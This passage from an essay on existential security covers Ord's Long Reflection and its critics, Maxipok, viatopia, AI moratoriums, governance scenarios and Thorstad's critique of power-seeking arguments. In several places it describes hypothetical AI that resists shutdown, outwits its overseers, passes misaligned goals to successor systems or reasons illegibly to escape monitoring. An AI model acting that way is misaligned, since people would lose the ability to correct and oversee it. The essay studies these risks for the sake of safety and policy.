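Ord saw part of this problem. In an endnote that MichaelA quotes, he accepts that a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe is itself a kind of lock-in. He proposes locking in a few constraints to prevent much worse ones, and making even those very hard, but not impossible, to overturn, as constitutions do. He would let a large supermajority choose human extinction, in the unlikely case that people came to see it as for the best. That leaves the problem of stopping reckless groups from acting alone during the reflection. MichaelA doubts that anyone has a detailed answer, but thinks a humanity that reached the reflection would be more likely to have a good one, since it might have needed some decent ideas to avoid catastrophe.

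Ord's answer works well if security requires only narrow agreements, such as a treaty on pathogens, but badly if it requires a world authority, because its designers would also influence who gets heard in the reflection and on what terms. Stocker and Hanson are probably right that the phases would overlap, but humanity could still make the early decisions as reversible as possible.

Hanson also objects to the delay itself. He argues that many small choices, by many people who influence one another, add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, which are exceptional events. People would also get used to a static world and start to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection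 might go on forever.

The usual reply is that Ord never asked for a freeze. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that he has explained that he didn't mean the Long Reflection as a very exact proposal, and he wrote that progress in most areas would continue. But this answers only part of the objection, because if ordinary life continues, so does the slow cultural drift that Hanson describes. The people who finish the reflection may have different values from those who started it. The delay would then protect against sudden irreversible acts but not gradual ones. That protection is still worth having, since a rush to settle the galaxy is a much bigger step than a change in manners. Even this smaller ban would need enforcing, because one group with a self-copying probe could break it. To prevent the reflection from going on forever, people could agree beforehand on a closing date and on how to divide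 resources if they still disagreed. A shorter reflection would help with both problems, and some people expect AI to compress centuries of thought into a few years.

A writer who posts as Larks thinks that pausing for a long reflection would make people worse at thinking. Larks is responding to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which proposes that societies experiment with different ways of life during the reflection and that people move to the ones they prefer. Larks argues that groups that misunderstood the world have suffered for it in hunting, war and trade. Without those pressures, Larks expects ideas to spread because they are fun to believe or because believers shame everyone else. Without economic growth, one person's gain would be another's loss, so people would use moral arguments to claim resources. Larks also sees a conflict in MacAskill's proposal, because MacAskill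 wants migration to show which societies are better but also wants to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate. If the most attractive country has to turn people away, migration no longer shows where people want to live.

Larks admits that it isn't clear whether MacAskill would prohibit growth, and Ord clearly wouldn't. Judging by Thorstad's calculations, exponential growth couldn't last for ten thousand years anyway. Competition also mostly tests whether beliefs are useful rather than right, and slaveholding empires won wars for thousands of years. But the worry about how ideas spread is reasonable. Ord himself writes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and he hopes that a culture of rigorous debate would give truth more weight. No one knows whether such a culture could last for centuries with little at stake from day to day.

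A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* wants people to reflect and expand at the same time, because long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience. This would keep the practical tests that Larks values. But a group holding a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely, so a mistake that people discovered later might be impossible to correct. Experimenting within one solar system seems like a reasonable compromise.

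Lukas Gloor questions how much option value is worth on "downside-focused" views, which in practice give priority to preventing bad outcomes such as vast amounts of suffering. Some people argue that even someone who holds such a view should put preventing extinction first, since wiser descendants could always decide not to settle space. Gloor replies that this option is needed least in a future controlled by careful, compassionate people who are willing to change their minds. He expects most of the suffering to come from futures where things go badly wrong and such people never get control, so leaving the choice to our descendants would not prevent it.

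I see no good answer to this objection for anyone who relies on option value alone to justify preventing extinction. Gloor does grant that option value matters somewhat, because there would still be some suffering to prevent after a long reflection, and descendants might discover considerations that change their priorities entirely. His objection weakens Ord's plan less, because Ord's existential security also requires humanity to avoid unrecoverable dystopia. But it does mean that work on preventing the worst futures can't wait for the reflection.

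### Whether security should always come first

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, proposed a rule of thumb he called Maxipok. Under this rule, people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue against it with an example. In their example, there is a 1 percent risk this century that terrorists will use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time.

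Let *V* be the value of the future without the government, and count extinction as zero. The expected values are then

without the government: 0.99 × *V* = 0.99*V*

with the government: 1 × 0.95*V* = 0.95*V*

Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice because it removes the risk, even though the expected result is worse by 0.04*V*. MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect into its "existential impact", from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its "trajectory impact", from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Here the existential impact is +0.01*V* and the trajectory impact is −0.05*V*.

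The government becomes the better option once it removes a risk of more than 5 percent. If it removed a risk of one in six, Ord's estimate for the century, the expected value of the future would be 0.95*V* with the government and 0.83*V* without it. So the example shows that the rule can fail, but it fails most readily when the remaining risk is small, because a higher risk justifies accepting more damage to the future in return for safety.

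MacAskill and Assadi say that Maxipok holds generally only if futures fall into two groups, nearly worthless and extremely good, with little in between and no way for anyone to move a future into the middle. They call this Dichotomy and consider three reasons to believe it.

- **Convergence.** Any decent civilisation might drift towards the best kind of society. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.
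- **A ceiling on value.** If a happy world of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible, most surviving civilisations might get near it. But there seems to be no matching floor on how bad things can get, so some futures could still be far worse than others.
- **Extreme differences in quality.** The best use of resources might be a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses, making anything else close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this.

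They add that different groups may divide up space. If only one group uses its share superbly, the future could have 10 percent of its maximum value, or 60 percent, depending on the size of that share. Anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect a spread of outcomes between the extremes. They also think this century is at least as likely to bring lock-in as extinction, so improvements other than avoiding catastrophe could last. In place of Maxipok, they propose working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

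One forum commenter replies that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. The same commenter suggests a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that steer humanity away from the best futures would lose over 90 percent of the value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another commenter points out that Maxipok is easier to coordinate on. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

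The point about coordination seems to me the better of the two. It also reveals a problem with the example, which assumes everyone knows that the government would make the future exactly 5 percent worse. Before a long reflection, people would disagree about the size of the loss, and some would call it a gain, whereas extinction is easier to recognise. Still, this is a reason to use Maxipok as a default, which MacAskill and Assadi can accept because they need only deny that it should be the sole priority.

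They criticise Bostrom's rule, which Ord, whom they thank for comments, doesn't follow strictly. He wants to preserve options as well as survival, is wary of world government, and allows that some ethical questions about the far future may turn out to be even more urgent than security. But the criticism does apply to the order of his phases. He expects that most questions about what future to aim for can wait until humanity is safe. If values and institutions may become permanent this century, some of those questions can't wait, and the people working on security will answer them, intentionally or not.

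### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia, meaning "by way of this place", as an intermediate stage from which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Aiming for this stage can still make sense, just as people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go.

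MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and has a bad record because each generation's ideal tends to appal later ones. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence.

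MacAskill describes the waystation using an idea from John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill thinks a society might have primary goods too, and suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society steer, including open options, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional.

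A long reflection could provide most of this, but so might a society that reflected while it grew, or one in which different groups tried different things under agreed limits. That flexibility avoids much of what Hanson and Larks dislike, but it also makes viatopia harder to use as a guide. In Ord's plan, safety comes first, whereas very low risk is only one item on MacAskill's list, and MacAskill doesn't say how much weight each item should get. The world government in MacAskill's example would improve safety and reduce openness, and someone aiming for viatopia would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

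## AI alignment and AI governance as routes to existential security

Unaligned AI makes up three-fifths of Ord's estimate of existential risk this century, so his plan depends on addressing it. In *The Precipice* he argues that humans control their own future because of mental abilities that no other species matches. If AI systems surpass humans in those abilities, humans will keep control only if the systems pursue the goals people intend or accept correction. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee either. A system with different goals would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it couldn't achieve those goals while switched off, and it might outwit the people trying to stop it.

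In the near term, alignment and governance both help preserve humanity's potential. Alignment research makes it less likely that people lose control of a particular system. Governance, meaning the laws, agreements and norms that shape who builds AI and how, can hold back systems that nobody knows how to align. Protecting that potential permanently is harder, because alignment has to work again for every new system. Suppose developers release one new generation of AI a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of control. The chance of at least one such loss within a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Alignment methods therefore have to keep improving, or governance has to limit what people build.

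### Ord's views in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Ord told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure whether his one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI should go up or down. He still found language models reassuring, but attributed this to luck, since nobody had chosen to build AI this way for safety reasons. He also still worried about the race between companies and saw evidence that they would cut corners to win.

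Ord also thought that existing rules were becoming less effective. Governments had planned to identify risky models by how much computation went into training them, but companies were increasingly getting better results by letting a model compute for longer each time someone used it. A company could give one internal user a million times the normal amount of computation, and this would look like a million ordinary users. Many rules also covered only released models, so a company could have a system beyond human ability without outsiders knowing. Ord wanted governments to require transparency about companies' best internal models too.

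Ord's boldest suggestion was a moratorium on AI beyond human level, like the moratoriums on human cloning and on genetic changes that children would inherit. In both cases, scientists close to the technology found that many of them were privately uneasy, discussed their concerns in public, and put the technology aside without ruling it out forever. Ord gave a similar moratorium on AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of working, and thought that was high enough to justify trying. As he admits, the comparison is imperfect, because AI offers much larger and quicker rewards to anyone who breaks the moratorium.

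By July 2026 Ord had signed a public call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says he prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium lasts until people decide to lift it. Before it is lifted, he would want people all over the world to discuss the question and at least half of them to think superintelligence is a good idea. He doesn't know exactly where to draw the line. It could be a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how fast they rise each year, or a cap on how much AI companies may use AI in their own research.

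Wiblin, the interviewer, worried that chips would pile up during a moratorium and that many companies would gather just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended. Ord replied that governments could also restrict ASML, the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He thought a long moratorium might get easier to maintain as investors wrote off their losses and people got used to it.

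Ord and Wiblin both liked a smaller first step, a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before answering, which lets researchers look for signs of trouble. Ord said that a method that made this reasoning illegible but gave a substantial advantage might be the worst piece of research ever done. He thinks a norm against illegible reasoning is already forming and compares it to the taboo on using nuclear weapons, though he admits that compliance could be hard to check.

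Ord thinks an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in capability caused by AI improving its successors, is credible but unlikely. Research involves finding new ideas as well as writing code, and in July he saw little evidence that AI could do the harder parts, though such evidence goes out of date quickly. Even a temporary speed-up could be dangerous, because capabilities might improve faster than alignment and governance, and society might miss the chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems. If five years of progress took only one, a company with a one-year lead could end up five years ahead, which would encourage racing and concentrate power. A misaligned system could also pass its goals on to the systems it helped to build. This danger matters most for lasting security, since one failure could corrupt every later generation, including the systems people were using to check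 for failures.

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive makes planning harder. Ord's median date is 2038, but his 80 percent range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He compares governments to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks that will take years. Similarly, some people should prepare for AI arriving very soon while others build institutions and negotiate treaties. A five-year project with a 50 percent chance of finishing too late still has five times the expected value of a quick project with a tenth of its impact.

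### Ways to lower the risk and keep it low

Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will become more obvious as systems approach that level. Racing to build it first would also be dangerous. If one country were about to make its rival's nuclear weapons useless, the rival would have a strong incentive to threaten or strike before that happened.

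An agreement would need verification, and Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the superpowers found they could saw bombers in half and leave the pieces where the other side's spy planes would see them. For AI, he suggests that two countries could each bring a million advanced chips to Geneva, test each other's chips, and then destroy them all or give them to an international organisation for humanitarian work. This would remove computing power even if neither side knew how many chips the other had.

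The swap might be a bad deal for the country with fewer chips, though. If one side had five million and the other had two million, giving up a million each would turn a lead of 2.5 to 1 into 4 to 1. The weaker side would probably ask for proportional cuts, but these require both sides to know the totals, which the swap was supposed to make unnecessary. Ord's example shows that people can invent ways to verify an agreement, but it doesn't yet show how unequal rivals could agree on terms.

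Other routes can begin without a treaty. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up AI applications that reduce risk. An AI forecaster with a good track record could warn governments about a new technology and give rival countries a shared view of what to expect. A negotiation tool could use each side's confidential information, without revealing it, to find a deal that both prefer to racing. AI could also screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop someone from making a pandemic virus.

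Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies would develop many of these tools anyway, but argue that speeding them up by even a few months could matter if a defence then arrived before the threat it was meant to counter. They suggest that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools. This seems a good way to preserve humanity's potential, since a small group can start without anyone's permission. It offers less lasting protection, because a head start of a few months eventually runs out, and a forecast helps only if someone acts on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that coordination tools could help a small clique hold on to power, or let humanity lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

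Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They compare four scenarios:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use it to halt frontier development together.
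- **US National Project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Private companies continue with little government interference, much as in 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
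| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and someone less worried about alignment would rate the alternatives to a halt more favourably. Their case for the off switch depends less on that worry, because a government that doesn't want to stop AI now might still want the option later, and the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

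Barnett and Scher also ask what a successful end to each scenario would look like. To satisfy Ord, the resulting world would need to have no significant annual risk of extinction. A halt alone wouldn't achieve this, and they call it an incomplete strategy that could require decades of research before development safely resumed. A halt with a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year would have a 45 percent chance of breaking down within 30 years. It would therefore provide time to find something more permanent, such as reliable alignment methods or institutions that could enforce limits indefinitely.

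Another proposal would make AI the permanent safeguard. A "night-watchman" superintelligence would keep the peace, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and do little else. It is named after the "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from force and fraud but otherwise leaves them alone. If the proposal worked, it would provide both of Ord's strands, and people could reflect for as long as they liked.

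The main objection is that the watchman would itself lock in power. Someone would have to decide what counts as a threat to the peace, and nobody could overrule a system strong enough to enforce that decision everywhere. Designers could let a large majority of humanity change the system's instructions, as Ord suggests for the few constraints he would lock in, but a faction could try to seize any mechanism for changing them. The proposal also requires people to have solved alignment already, and to an unusually high standard, because they might get no second chance. So it is a possible use for aligned AI after a halt, but a poor substitute for a halt.

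### Whether aligned AI would leave time to reflect

When Ord took questions about his book in 2020, one reader saw a conflict between aligned AI and the Long Reflection. The reader asked why the reflection would be long if a superintelligent system that shared human goals could do much of the thinking itself or help people think faster. If people had to give the system its goals, they would also apparently need to finish most of their reflection before they built it.

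The length of the long reflection probably matters less than Ord's figure of centuries suggests. That figure was a guess, and a much shorter reflection would do just as well if people reached equally good conclusions. AI could speed up finding and checking arguments. It would do less to speed up experience, since people can't learn what it is like to live under a social arrangement for thirty years by reading about it for a week.

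Whether people must settle their values before aligning AI depends on what they want the AI to do. A system that carries out limited instructions and accepts correction doesn't need a complete theory of the good, but one that acts freely to improve the world, and that people can't stop, needs something close to it. The first kind is much easier to combine with Ord's plan, though people must still decide early on who may instruct it and what it should refuse to do.

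MacAskill gave a partial answer in his 2018 conversation with the Future of Life Institute, where he wanted AI to supply the arguments and people to make the judgments. People would formally keep control, but a system that chose which arguments they heard could strongly influence their conclusions. Ord complained in July 2026 that current models write what their users will find convincing. He would prefer a model that laid out the facts and pointed out the greatest weaknesses in its own argument. MacAskill's proposal requires something like that, along with several independent systems that can criticise one another. In 2024 work on AI strategy, Cotton-Barratt treats good reflection as a goal for the transition to advanced AI, which suits this problem better than leaving reflection until afterwards.

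Ord has moved partly in the same direction. He thinks a moratorium should be lifted only if at least half of humanity supports superintelligence, which would require a worldwide discussion about the future before the technology that might make humanity secure is built. This would bring one of the largest questions he left to the Long Reflection forward into the first phase, though it wouldn't settle all of them.

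### If the arguments about power-seeking are weak

Much of the case for these measures assumes that advanced AI might try to take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments for this assumption fail. They usually start from the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad replies that a system might not pursue power even if it would be useful, and that a system could pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

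One reply is that developers may accidentally train AI to have bad goals. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into a willingness to disempower humanity. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

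Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They prove that under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves only one state, so most of these agents would avoid it.

Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose to go there. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, counting options is a poor way to predict what it would do. Training also doesn't shuffle rewards at random. Many possible sets of values would lead a person to rob an old lady instead of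 helping her across the street, but it isn't mere luck when someone helps.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence about real systems. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model could recognise the right answer, not that it would act on it. Ord made this distinction when he told 80,000 Hours that AI now has most of our moral knowledge, but that it remains a big question whether the knowledge guides what it does. Thorstad shows that people shouldn't treat catastrophic power-seeking as the expected result of building capable AI, but not that it is too unlikely to worry about.

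Even if he is right and the risk from unaligned AI is negligible, Ord's other estimates would leave a total risk of about 7 percent this century, roughly half of it from engineered pandemics. At a constant 7 percent per century, humanity would last only about 14 centuries on average, so it would still need existential security, but security would be easier to reach. If the risk halved every century, humanity would have about an 87 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe indefinitely, compared with about 70 percent if the risk started at one in six.

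If misaligned AI posed little danger, the priorities would change more than the plan. A moratorium on superintelligence would be much harder to justify, since it would delay the benefits of AI to prevent a very small risk. AI tools for forecasting and defence would be safer to rely on. Governments would still have reason to monitor powerful systems, because terrorists or would-be dictators could misuse AI with no goals of its own. Thorstad adds that weaker arguments for AI risk make spending on problems such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

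### A test case from late 2026

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement a White House accord of September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments.

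*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

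Sorting these measures into Ord's two strands is this report's interpretation; neither Ord nor either government has proposed it. The White House commitments mainly help preserve humanity's potential. Safety teams and auditors could catch a dangerous system in the next few years, and auditors who could inspect unreleased models would provide some of the transparency Ord asked for in 2025. But the commitments are voluntary, the companies are all American, and the auditors are due to be in place before the minimum standards. Unless those standards said when a company had to stop, it could pass an audit and still build something that nobody knows how to control.

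The Manchester Compact is closer to protecting, because an international norm of human control could outlast any one government or generation of AI. It is still a proposal, and agreeing on a principle is much easier than verifying that a rival follows it. To provide lasting protection, it would need inspections, measurable limits, and consequences for breaking them. Neither initiative would yet provide the off switch that Barnett and Scher want the world to build before it is needed.
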